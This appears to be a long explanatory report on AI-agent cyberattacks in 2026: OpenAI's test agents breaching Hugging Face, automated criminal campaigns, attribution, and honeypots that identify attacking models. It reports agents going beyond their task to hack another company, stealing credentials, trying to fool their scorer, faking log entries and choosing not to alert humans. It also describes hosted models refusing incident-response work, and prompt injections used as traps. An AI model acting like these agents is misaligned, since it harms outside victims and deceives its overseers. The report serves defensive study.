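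Delangue credited the speed of the defence with winning the battle, but this probably needs qualifying too. A later investigation found that many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped running at the same moment, about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. The investigators think an outside process ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. Activity had already fallen a long way by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

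Anyone who tried to identify the attacker from the resources the attack required would have suspected a state or a rich criminal group, but the source was a routine test. That reasoning had worked for Stuxnet. Here, the agents used several zero-days and kept going for more than four days, and Evron reports an estimate of $100,000 for the AI usage on the attacker's side. Schneier asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and thinks the result would have been "an international crisis". An investigator who knew only what Hugging Face knew on 16 July could not have ruled out a Chinese company as the source.

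The logs also contained false evidence that nobody had planted. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, writes on the site of the training company SANS that responders had to work through agents' monologues, invented output and pieces of benchmark code that looked just like rootkits, the programs intruders use to hide their presence. They could not reliably tell the false evidence from the real, so they rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure from clean copies. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face had described separating real damage from "decoy activity". Some of those decoys may have been left over from the benchmark, though Hugging Face has not said so.

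### The hosted models that refused to help

Hugging Face used AI models to analyse the attack because people could not read 17,000 events quickly. It first tried leading models hosted by other companies. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained that these systems "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

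The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. According to Hugging Face, the model helped finish in hours work that would usually take days. It also deciphered most of the instructions that the agents had encrypted. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own computers, the company could analyze the logs without sending the stolen credentials in them to anyone else.

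David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, used the episode to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Delangue similarly argued for open models, which are also his company's business. Hugging Face was more careful in its written disclosure, stating that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The refusals are hard to avoid if a provider judges each request only by its content, because a defender asking to have an attack explained and a criminal asking to have one improved can submit the same code.

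A provider can avoid this by checking in advance who its users are. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for security teams, but only after the attack (OpenAI, 2026). Lee recommends that defenders test an open-weight model before they need one, and doubts that an exception process is an adequate fallback in an emergency. That seems right for a company of Hugging Face's size, but a small business may lack the hardware to run such a model or the staff to check its conclusions. It would probably do better to arrange access with a provider beforehand.

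### OpenAI asks as a customer

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the enquiry to 16 July, but OpenAI's own report gives 17 July.) Nobody at OpenAI seems to have connected the news with its own tests, although Hugging Face had described a swarm of agents on a security-research harness and OpenAI had been running a very large one that week.

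OpenAI had also received several warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other on a server meant only to supply them with software packages. By 26 May some had used that server to reach the internet, and around then an internal team saw an agent using the notes and getting online without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package server as both a message board and a route into other systems. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

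The agents' heavy use of the package server then made it fail late on 4 July. Responders who looked into the failure the next day found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the server and created an unauthorised account. They took the server offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the server's developer. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by the early hours of 8 July.

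The responders had therefore found the right culprit twice before the attack on Hugging Face began, but each time they treated the problem as a fault in one server. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed or understand what it meant for agents to be communicating. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) accuses OpenAI of repeatedly failing to monitor and respond over two months, even though everything happened on its own systems and in something close to English. OpenAI accepts that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. It also estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is hard to check, and an earlier alert might not have prevented the breach, since the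 people who received the June and July alerts decided to carry on.

An operator with complete records can evidently fail to attribute an attack because it isn't looking for one. GTG-1002's operators had to hide their purpose from Anthropic, but nobody at OpenAI was hiding anything from its security team, which had no particular reason to search test logs for evidence of a crime against another company.

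### How the two investigations met

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity connected to OpenAI's package server. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. They still saw no connection with Hugging Face, but the alert eventually led to an explanation of the intrusion there.

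While working out how the agents had attacked the package server, the security team found that the agents had been storing files in an account at an outside company, which OpenAI's report calls Organization 1. The account belonged to one of that company's users, whose login details were already exposed on the internet. OpenAI preserved the files and found Hugging Face credentials among them. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again, this time so that Hugging Face could cancel the credentials.

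Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own intrusion. It added that its investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's internal package server and had found the same Organization 1 account in their evidence.

OpenAI concludes from the matching credentials only that the two companies were possibly investigating the same incident, and this caution was justified. The agents had collected some Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally left on the public internet, where two unrelated intruders could each have found them. The agents had stolen others from inside Hugging Face, and a match on those would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI doesn't say in its report which kind the two matching credentials were.

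The storage account has a similar weakness, because anyone who found its exposed login could use it. But two unrelated groups would be unlikely to choose the same stranger's account in the same week to attack the same company. The server name is stronger evidence than the account, since few people outside OpenAI would have known it, but on its own it identifies only a machine. Criminals who had taken over OpenAI's server and attacked Hugging Face from there could have left the same name behind, just as George's attack in Lin's example came from Karen's computer.

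OpenAI could exclude that explanation because it had the transcripts of its agents carrying out the attack. Hugging Face had the server's name, but nothing public shows when its investigators noticed it or whether they understood whose server it was. The companies pieced together the answer during a conversation about cancelling some passwords. If the agents had caused no further trouble at OpenAI after 13 July, that conversation might have happened much later or not at all.

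On 21 July, OpenAI published a statement naming GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had released that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model", which it later described as an internal prototype. OpenAI also said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July. OpenAI had not detected the attack on Hugging Face, though a reader could easily take the statement to mean that it had. Delangue praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

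Even after the admission, some outsiders did not realize that Hugging Face and OpenAI had described the same intrusion. The security vendor NeuralTrust published a table comparing the two accounts as separate incidents, one by an "unknown threat actor" and one by OpenAI's models.

Others doubted the story itself. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until somebody independent confirmed it, because it showed off what the company's models could do. That advice was reasonable in July but is much less so now, because Hugging Face and OpenAI reached the same conclusion from different records, and OpenAI had plenty of reasons not to want the blame.

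### What the agents were after

Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions. The five datasets fit this conclusion well. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the company's timeline, told Forlini that every destructive command the agent sent to a cloud service included an option to simulate the action without performing it, which also fits. Together these are good evidence against sabotage or extortion. OpenAI gave the same explanation on 21 July, describing its models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym.

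The agents' reasoning suggests a slightly different aim. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts over six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that the agents already had a way to get the answers. An agent passes an ExploitGym task by submitting a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. Within hours of setting up a new message board on 8 July, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task.

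The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. So instead of simply submitting the flags, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without leaving OpenAI's systems.

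An investigator with only Hugging Face's logs could hardly have discovered this, because an agent looking for answers would open the same benchmark files as one looking for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's technical report, published at about the same time, still describes agents trying to find solutions online. Hundreds of agents were involved, so each description may be true of some of them.

OpenAI's findings also help explain why the agents tried to cheat. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved, and many of these are probably impossible. The 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents were mostly stuck on tasks that probably had no legitimate solution, and OpenAI had trained the unreleased model to be very persistent.

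According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, and joined in because they expected it to help the group. The transcripts contradict Forlini's suggestion in July that the models may not have seen their actions as cheating. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the case for general readers, reports that three agents considered warning a human but no agent did.

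Many agents also tried to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contain at least one faked entry, where an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. In every case where the agents explained themselves, they were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than a person, although an investigator would normally take faked entries as a sign of a guilty operator hiding evidence. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but they could have missed subtler fakes.

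The agents did little to disguise their written reasoning, even though a scorer with full access would have seen it. That makes the reasoning better evidence of their aims than the commands they ran. But people read only a small part of it. Some transcripts ran to many millions of tokens (a token is roughly a short word), so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to read them. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have.

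OpenAI supplied all of the data for the investigation by Wijk and colleagues and could remove confidential details from the published version. The investigators took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge in a footnote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, several of which are embarrassing to OpenAI, so it is less likely that the arrangement softened the main findings.

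The records are about as clear as such records can be that no person ordered the attack. Each agent had instructions to use one particular flaw in one test program, with a warning that any other approach would fail. Many agents did receive orders to work on the attack, but from other agents. One agent, which had a large budget and gave itself a name beginning with PHASEONE, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and some of them concerned Hugging Face.

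People did make decisions that led to the attack, though none of those decisions amounted to intending to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff turned off safeguards, unknowingly set impossible tasks, and restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. Whether these decisions make OpenAI legally responsible is at issue in California's lawsuit against the company, which a later section covers.

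### How many agents there were

Published accounts give very different numbers of attackers. Hugging Face's timeline refers throughout to "the agent", as if there had been only one. Other accounts give figures of 700 and about 1,200.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and roughly 700 of those took part in the attack. Leech and Fraser report that 1,196 agents found the board, which is also the number of transcripts OpenAI identified by searching for the board's address. *The Hugging Face Incident* gives 1,206. The true total is probably a little higher, because Wijk and colleagues could trace most but not quite all of the messages to a transcript they had. While the attack was under way, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. About 95% of the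 attacking agents ran on the unreleased model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face understandably mistook the agents for one intruder, since they shared tools, credentials and a single outside base. The mistake doesn't change who was responsible, because OpenAI had started them all, but it does affect how to interpret their behaviour. A single agent breaking into another company might have been a freak result. Here, OpenAI had tried to keep hundreds of agents apart, and nearly all of them joined in once they heard about the attack, which suggests that the models had a fairly general tendency to behave this way under those conditions.

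### What outsiders found in public

The agents also left a large amount of evidence on the open internet, which nobody put together until September. Three people at a start-up called Parse learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking for traces of this, they found a handful of links on a public link-shortening service. Each link held a fragment of code and the address of the next link. The fragments in one chain joined to form a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network, and another chain referred to OpenAI's internal package server.

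They then collected the service's links from the period of the attack and worked through millions of them. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published with several other researchers on 25 September, reconstructs more than 80,000 pieces of code and data from almost a million links. The material shows agents searching Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their test, labelling stolen credentials "LOOT" and trying to delete traces of their work. The Slack searches fit what Wijk and colleagues found about the agents' aim, but an investigator who saw only the "LOOT" label and the deletions would probably have suspected ordinary thieves.

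Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched what its own investigators had found and that it had already cancelled the credentials. It had known that the agents used link shorteners but had not known about these links, which had been public for more than two months. The confirmation matters because anyone can create a short link, so the researchers could not have proved from the links alone that the code came from the attack.

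The reconstruction also doesn't establish whether the programs that agents tried to run worked. It covers only what passed through the link shortener, and the researchers withheld credentials, personal data, details of Hugging Face's infrastructure and anything they had not yet decoded. The links would not normally reveal which model wrote a program, what its instructions were or how many agents took part. Swarm traces uses a figure of 700 agents, which matches the one Wijk and colleagues had already published from OpenAI's records.

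The researchers also had a large advantage because it had been known since July that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Someone who found the same links on 14 July would have seen a program aimed at Hugging Face and a reference to a server at OpenAI. That would have been a strong reason to contact OpenAI, and doing so might have saved several days. But the links would not have shown whether the attacker was an OpenAI employee, an intruder using OpenAI's server or a test that had gone wrong.

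In *The Great Escape*, an analysis for Cisco's Talos team, Fetterman (2026) describes the swarm's activity as "fully traceable through public records". This is fair if the public records include the reports that OpenAI and the outside investigators chose to publish. The links alone let a stranger follow much of what the agents did, but the evidence that no person wanted them to do it came from OpenAI's own files.

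## Automated criminal campaigns of 2026 and the traces they left

Nobody ordered the intrusion at Hugging Face, but other people were deliberately building agents that could attack without supervision. On 16 November 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described one such system, which Google's threat analysts named exploit_agent. They believe it carried out the first cyberattack in which AI ran every stage of the intrusion without human involvement.

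The campaigns that investigators uncovered in 2026 are good evidence that AI attacks are faster than attacks by humans, as people who warn about them often claim. These people also often claim that AI attacks are stealthier and harder to attribute. The campaigns give much less support to the claim about stealth, and the evidence on attribution is mixed.

### What exploit_agent automated

When a software maker fixes a security flaw, it publishes a new version of its code. Anyone with both versions can compare them, and the differences often show where the flaw was. An attacker who finds the flaw this way can break into computers that haven't been updated. Skilled people have done this by hand for years.

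According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, exploit_agent continuously compared widely used software before and after each patch, inferred the flaw that had been fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. The system linked several agents, some running on leading models and some on models that the operator hosted privately. Investigators also found scripts for exploring a network from inside, guessing passwords and installing webshells (small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely). One script deleted webshells that rival attackers had left behind.

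Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google's analysts learned this from a server the operator had left exposed to the internet. The server also held data stolen from victims. The operator seemed mostly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

The claim that exploit_agent worked "without a human" means that nobody had to direct the steps between the patch and the break-in, whereas the people behind GTG-1002 approved each attack. Somebody still built the system, supplied the keys that let it use the models, and presumably decided to target French websites. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had no human direction either, so exploit_agent can be the first only among attacks that somebody intended.

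Even that is open to dispute. Three days before Google's announcement, Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) reported that frameworks such as Hephaestus fully automate the attack chain. An operator can install Hephaestus with one script and control it through the messaging app Telegram. Google had said in September that it had seen no fully autonomous attacks on real targets. The two companies may be using different standards for full autonomy, since finding a flaw from a patch is harder than running existing tools in sequence.

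It is also unclear how much damage exploit_agent did. The stolen data show that at least some break-ins worked, but Matthews (2026) points out in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations were affected. Google also has a product to sell, and the short public statement that accompanied its report, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), advertises the company's AI defence service.

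### Why Google said "Russian-speaking"

Google attributed the operation to Russian speakers because of Russian-language comments in the code, but did not name a group or state. One comment, in a configuration file, is an instruction for whoever sets up the system to enter their API keys "right here, not in the chat."

That is an odd thing for a criminal to write in their own file. It sounds more like an AI coding assistant telling its user not to paste secret keys into the conversation. If so, the user was probably talking to the assistant in Russian, which would be better evidence of their language than an ordinary comment. But the file could have come with code that the operator bought or copied from somebody else, in which case the comment is evidence about that person instead.

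Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the people capable of such an operation are Russian speakers, that 40% of those speakers would leave comments in Russian, and that only 2% of the others would. By Bayes' rule, finding Russian comments raises the probability that the operator is a Russian speaker from 30% to about 90%. If 10% of the others would leave Russian comments, because they copied the code or wanted to mislead investigators, the probability rises only to 63%.

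Google was right to go no further than identifying the language, because even in the better case the comments can't show whether their writer was a criminal in Moscow, a criminal in Kyiv or an officer in Russian military intelligence. All three might write comments in Russian, so the language barely changes their relative odds. The choice of targets doesn't help much. A Russian intelligence service might well be interested in French media, but it is harder to see what it would want with entertainment websites, and deleting rivals' webshells looks more like criminals competing for the same servers.

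### How much faster

The best-documented example of a fast campaign is a mass theft of login credentials that Mandiant, now part of Google, traced to a suspected criminal. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and assembled a group of agents there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. The agents followed prewritten playbooks for scanning for weaknesses and collecting credentials. They fixed their own errors and switched between network addresses without help, and they compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations.

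Planning, building and running the operation took less than six hours. It isn't clear whether that includes the original break-in, which ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* counts in one passage and seems to leave out in another. The six hours certainly don't include the time spent writing the playbooks, but the attacker can reuse those, so six hours may be a fair estimate for the next operation.

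Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated another fast intrusion. According to *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026), an attacker using autonomous agents breached a company's network within hours.

For most defenders, though, the length of any one intrusion matters less than the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first working exploit, which is how long they have to install the update. Riley gives the example of two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, which attackers were already exploiting in late August 2026. Within a day of the flaws' disclosure, researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after disclosure, the security firm GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations and had probably used language models in the same way. At one organisation,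 the intruders went from their first foothold to administrator control of the network within minutes.

An organisation that installs updates once a month has no good defence against this. Installing them within a day would have protected it from the campaign GreyNoise tracked, but not from the August attacks, which happened before any fix was available.

Google's monthly counts of exploited zero-days are often cited alongside these cases. According to Otto, Google counted 22 in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the August count. If zero-days turned up independently at a rate of 11 a month, only about 0.2% of months would have 22 or more. The true probability is higher because attackers often use several zero-days together (the August figure presumably includes both PaperCut flaws), but the rise from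 2025 is still large.

It is less certain what the counts show about AI, because they measure how many flaws attackers were caught exploiting, not who found the flaws or how. Defenders also use AI to detect attacks, which could raise the count even if attackers were doing nothing new. exploit_agent would not have added to the count, because it worked from patches, and a patched flaw is no longer a zero-day. Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to use AI models on patched flaws, since there is a limited amount of code to examine. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told Matthews that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a much larger scale.

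More exploits do not necessarily mean more working ones. Within days of the PHP fixes of October 2026 (covered in a later section), hundreds of supposed exploits appeared. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

People also still did some of the important work. In a campaign that Unit 42 reported in July 2026, the agent chose targets, found exploit tools and launched attacks by itself, but the confirmed damage came from manual exploitation. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) describes a later campaign in which human operators ran 25 operations over August and September against semiconductor companies, defence policy organisations and civil society groups. They targeted at least 19 organisations and got into, or took data from, ten. This looks like a much higher success rate than a year earlier, when GTG-1002 succeeded against a handful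 of about 30 targets. However, Unit 42 couldn't link every operation to a target, so there may have been more than 19.

### Noise and stealth

Google's analysts found that agents running without restrictions leave a noisy trail, which for now makes them easier to detect. That fits the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the intruders made thousands of failed attempts. A careful human intruder might try one password on one system and wait a day, but an agent that fails usually tries something else at once, and each failure can leave a line in a log.

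McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks*, also describe these intrusions as noisy. Their agreement adds only a little evidence, because they work for Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns and that contributed to Google's research on the subject. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), researchers at the competitor Unit 42, found in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that the attackers' agents used standard tools but still left distinctive traces of how they operated.

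Some of the traces are in the code. Trent (2026), in *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts*, cites JadePuffer, an extortion operation that the security firm Sysdig documented in mid-2026. The programs Sysdig recovered contained long comments in plain English explaining why the agent was going after certain databases first and what each step was for. People who write malware hardly ever do this. Trent considers such comments an increasingly reliable sign that an agent ran the attack, but they mainly show that a model wrote the code. A person can ask a chatbot for a script and run it by hand. An operator can also have the comments removed, so their absence means very little.

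More generally, investigators can study only the attacks they find, so the evidence on noise would miss any quiet agents. Google's finding is also about agents running without restrictions. An operator who cared about stealth could limit an agent to a few attempts an hour, for example, but that would give up much of the speed, which most operators currently seem to prefer over stealth.

Attackers may not lose much by being noisy. Noise helps a defender only if someone reacts in time, and an alarm that a person reads the next morning is little use against an intruder who gained control of the network within minutes. Talos warns that these frameworks can move too fast for people to identify an attack, assess it and respond. Automatic responses, such as locking an account that suddenly makes hundreds of failed logins, avoid the delay but will sometimes lock out an employee.

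A noisy attack can still appear to come from a harmless source. In the six-hour case, the agents attacked other organisations from the first victim's network addresses, so their traffic seemed to come from a legitimate company. Talos has seen frameworks use residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home internet connections. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* that Amazon executives think attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces.

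Other tricks target the AI that defenders use. Google's September research, as SiliconANGLE summarises it, includes malware containing extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. The attackers probably hoped that an AI security scanner would refuse to process the file and so miss the malicious code beneath the text. This was plausible, because hosted models had refused to process Hugging Face's real attack logs in July. A scanner would defeat the trick if it treated a refusal as a warning rather than a reason to skip the file.

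### Shared tools

Many attackers now use the same few frameworks, so identifying the framework reveals little about who is using it. One example is ARTEX, which someone using the name Autumn-27 published on GitHub in July 2026 for authorised security testing. The operator supplies a target and an objective, a planner agent divides the work into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with ordinary security tools and record their findings in a shared file. ARTEX works with various language models. Within weeks of its release, attackers were using it in real intrusions. Talos associates it with several groups that have different motives and habits, mostly criminals after money and groups linked to China. Talos also found more than 700 copies of PentAGI, a similar framework, reachable on the internet, though some presumably belong to legitimate testers.

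Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) reports that the August and September campaign used Cairn, which is also an open-source framework. Google saw Cairn in an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. One group interested in American defence technology could be behind both, but the shared framework is hardly evidence of that. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a similar overlap between a campaign involving Taiwan and the lone operator in Unit 42's July report. Tenable treats them as separate, although both used the same agent framework.

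CyberStrikeAI is an open-source attack platform whose developer appears to be Chinese. In early 2026 the security firm Team Cymru found it on a server that a Russian-speaking criminal had used in a campaign against more than 600 firewalls. An investigator who recovered only the tool might have wrongly attributed the campaign to China.

The scale of an attack is also poor evidence of who is behind it. In the BOSSAI operation, one operator ran 12 agents against targets in 11 countries. A few years ago, that reach would have suggested a team, perhaps one funded by a government.

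Attribution is still possible. Wiz has attributed some attempted intrusions with ARTEX to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, even though anyone can download ARTEX. Even when the software doesn't help identify an attacker, their servers, targets and earlier activity are still evidence. ARTEX also has no built-in system for controlling the computers it compromises, so operators add their own, and Talos has seen it alongside several. Other attackers can get most of these tools too, but an unusual combination is better evidence than any single tool.

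### Cheaper false flags

Whoever made Olympic Destroyer had to study another group's malware to imitate it. An operator today could tell an agent to write its comments in Persian, work Tehran office hours and use the tools of a known Iranian group. Repeating this for every victim would take almost no effort. Because one prompt can produce all of these clues, their agreement is very weak evidence of who was responsible. The agent could probably also check that a forged header matched the program it was attached to, a mismatch that exposed the Olympic Destroyer forgery.

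It is hard to tell how often attackers use false flags, since a successful one looks like an ordinary attribution. Most criminals probably don't bother, because someone stealing passwords for money wants to avoid being identified but gains little from framing Iran in particular. A state attacking a rival has more to gain from a false flag, but also more to lose if the forgery is discovered.

Automating the deception also creates a risk for the attacker. An operator who has an agent fake a clue must write the instruction down, which someone faking it by hand would not need to do. That instruction may survive in the harness's logs or the model provider's records, where it would be strong evidence that the operator faked the clue deliberately.

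### Careless operators and careless agents

Investigators have obtained logs of this kind several times because attackers failed to protect them. In the July case, the agent accidentally started a file server in its own home directory, which exposed its operator's files to the internet. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that his team could read the configuration files and the operator's instructions to the models, and could watch the operator test various attacks.

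Unit 42 used those files to identify the main model as DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name, and the harness as the open-source Hermes Agent. The operator was a Chinese speaker who controlled the agent through Telegram and used the names "knaithe" and "KnYuan". The language evidence is stronger than it was for exploit_agent, because investigators had the operator's working files rather than only comments in code. The aliases may be even more useful, since investigators have sometimes traced a handle to a real person, as a researcher did with "cpyy".

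Wiz had similar luck in November, when an operator's leaked logs let McCarthy and Ramati study one attack from both sides. Such logs help identify the attacker, and comparing them with the victim's records also shows which of the agent's actions the defences missed. A victim can't normally learn that from its own logs.

Agents probably make such leaks more common. An operator who lets a model run a server also relies on it to keep that server secure, and a model used to break into other people's computers may make basic mistakes in protecting the server it runs. Agents also leave more evidence, since their logs can contain the instructions, the reasoning and the result of every command, most of which a human hacker keeps in their head.

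But these leaks mostly identify software and, at best, an alias. Neither exploit_agent's server nor the knaithe files led investigators to a sponsor they were prepared to name publicly. As with the noisy intrusions, investigators know about these cases because somebody slipped up. A careful intelligence service would leave fewer files behind, and governments would most want to identify that kind of attacker.

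Some capable groups are already more careful about where their models run. Google suspects that UNC6508, an allegedly Chinese-linked group that spies on medical and military research, has installed open-weight models inside cloud systems it has broken into. No provider can see the group's prompts, and the victim pays for the computing. But this leaves the model, and possibly its logs, on a computer that the victim controls and can hand over to investigators.

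## Identifying the model behind an attack: the honeypot experiments

In July 2026, Unit 42 learned which model and harness an attacker was using because the attacker's agent had exposed its own files. Most defenders see only the requests that reach their systems and any commands the intruder runs there. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defender in that position can identify the model and the harness. They picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, mostly by getting the agents to give their own names.

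### Early honeypots for AI agents

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) tried to find out whether AI agents were attacking anyone. They set up decoy servers that accepted remote logins, and planted messages in them addressed to language models. One message contained an instruction to run a meaningless command before continuing with the task. This is a prompt injection, text meant to make a model follow somebody else's instructions. An ordinary attack script would not respond to it. A curious person might, but would need several seconds to read and type, whereas the agents they tested beforehand typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

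In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts and eight possible AI agents. In one of the flagged sessions, the attacker often took more than ten seconds between commands, so it was probably a person. When only about one attempt in a million comes from an agent, a test that wrongly flags one ordinary attempt in a million produces as many false detections as real ones. The campaigns of 2026 leave little doubt that agents are much more common now, which makes a positive result easier to believe.

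Prompt injection has become less useful because developers train models to resist it. Pasquini and colleagues planted a well-known injection in a decoy, asking the agent to report its model, and ran it 30 times against five models. The agents often responded, but never with the name of their own model. In the 21 runs where the researchers examined the agents' reactions, every agent recognised the injection while it was still attacking, and 12 went on to call the machine a honeypot or a trap. One agent, reporting to its operator, recommended flagging the decoy in case other agents came across it.

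### Asking for paperwork

Pasquini and colleagues designed decoys that make providing the same information a routine condition of access. They call these decoys shibboleth traps, after the story in the Book of Judges in which people revealed their identity by how they pronounced a word.

One trap poses as a server that issues keys for updating computers at electricity substations. An agent reaches it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. MCP has an optional feature that lets a server ask the visitor's model to write text. The trap makes this feature compulsory and requires the visitor to say which model will write the text. It then asks for several short documents, including an entry in an operator's log, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. The agent gets the keys, which are bait, only after writing the last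 one. Companies often require similar paperwork, so the requests don't look out of place. When the researchers used this trap on the five models that had resisted the injection, the agents correctly named their model in 14 of 15 runs.

Some requests reveal more than others. Most agents will load the front page of a website in much the same way, but two models asked to make up a log entry may write quite different ones. Pasquini and colleagues call any point where an agent must supply some input a gate, and define the discriminative power of a gate $g$ as

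$$\delta(g) = \mathbb{E}_{c \neq c'}\left[\mathrm{TV}\big(g(A_c),\, g(A_{c'})\big)\right]$$

In this formula, $A_c$ is an agent with configuration $c$, a particular model in a particular harness, and $g(A_c)$ is the probability distribution over the inputs that agent might give. TV is the total variation distance between two such distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each possible input. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs of different configurations.

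Suppose a gate asks for a username. One agent types "admin" 70% of the time and "root" 30%, while another types "admin" 40% of the time and "root" 60%. The probabilities differ by 0.3 for each name, so the distance is 0.3. An investigator who knew these probabilities, and thought the two agents equally likely beforehand, could correctly identify the agent 65% of the time from a single login. That accuracy would be 50% at a distance of 0 and 100% at a distance of 1.

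Nobody can calculate this exactly for a gate that accepts free text, because there are too many possible inputs, so the researchers estimate it by simulation. An AI agent designs a trap, other agents attack it, and another agent tries to sort the recorded attacks by attacker without being told which agent made each one. Afterwards the researchers ask the attacking agents whether they suspected a decoy and use the replies to improve the trap.

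### Choosing among several names

Agents often give more than one name. In about a third of the runs, the agent gave at least one false name, typically that of a retired model. Thirteen of the 15 models gave the name of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once, perhaps because that name is common in training data. One agent running on Grok 4.6 tried to connect 123 times under 69 different names or spellings.

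Pasquini and colleagues accept the first valid name an agent gives. A name is valid if it has the right format, belongs to a language model and is not on a list of common false answers they drew up beforehand. In one run, the trap rejected six names from that list before the agent correctly named Claude Sonnet 5 on its seventh attempt. The trap never shows an example of an acceptable name, because agents would copy it.

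Taking the first name the agent gives, of any kind, identifies the right model in 76% of runs. The rule raises this to 89%. No rule for choosing among names could do much better, because this one found the true name in all but one of the runs where the agent ever gave it.

### Recognising a model by its prose

When an agent never gives its true name, the investigator has to rely on its writing. In one run, Kimi K3 used the name of a retired Google model throughout, and the only useful evidence was the log entry it had made up for the substation.

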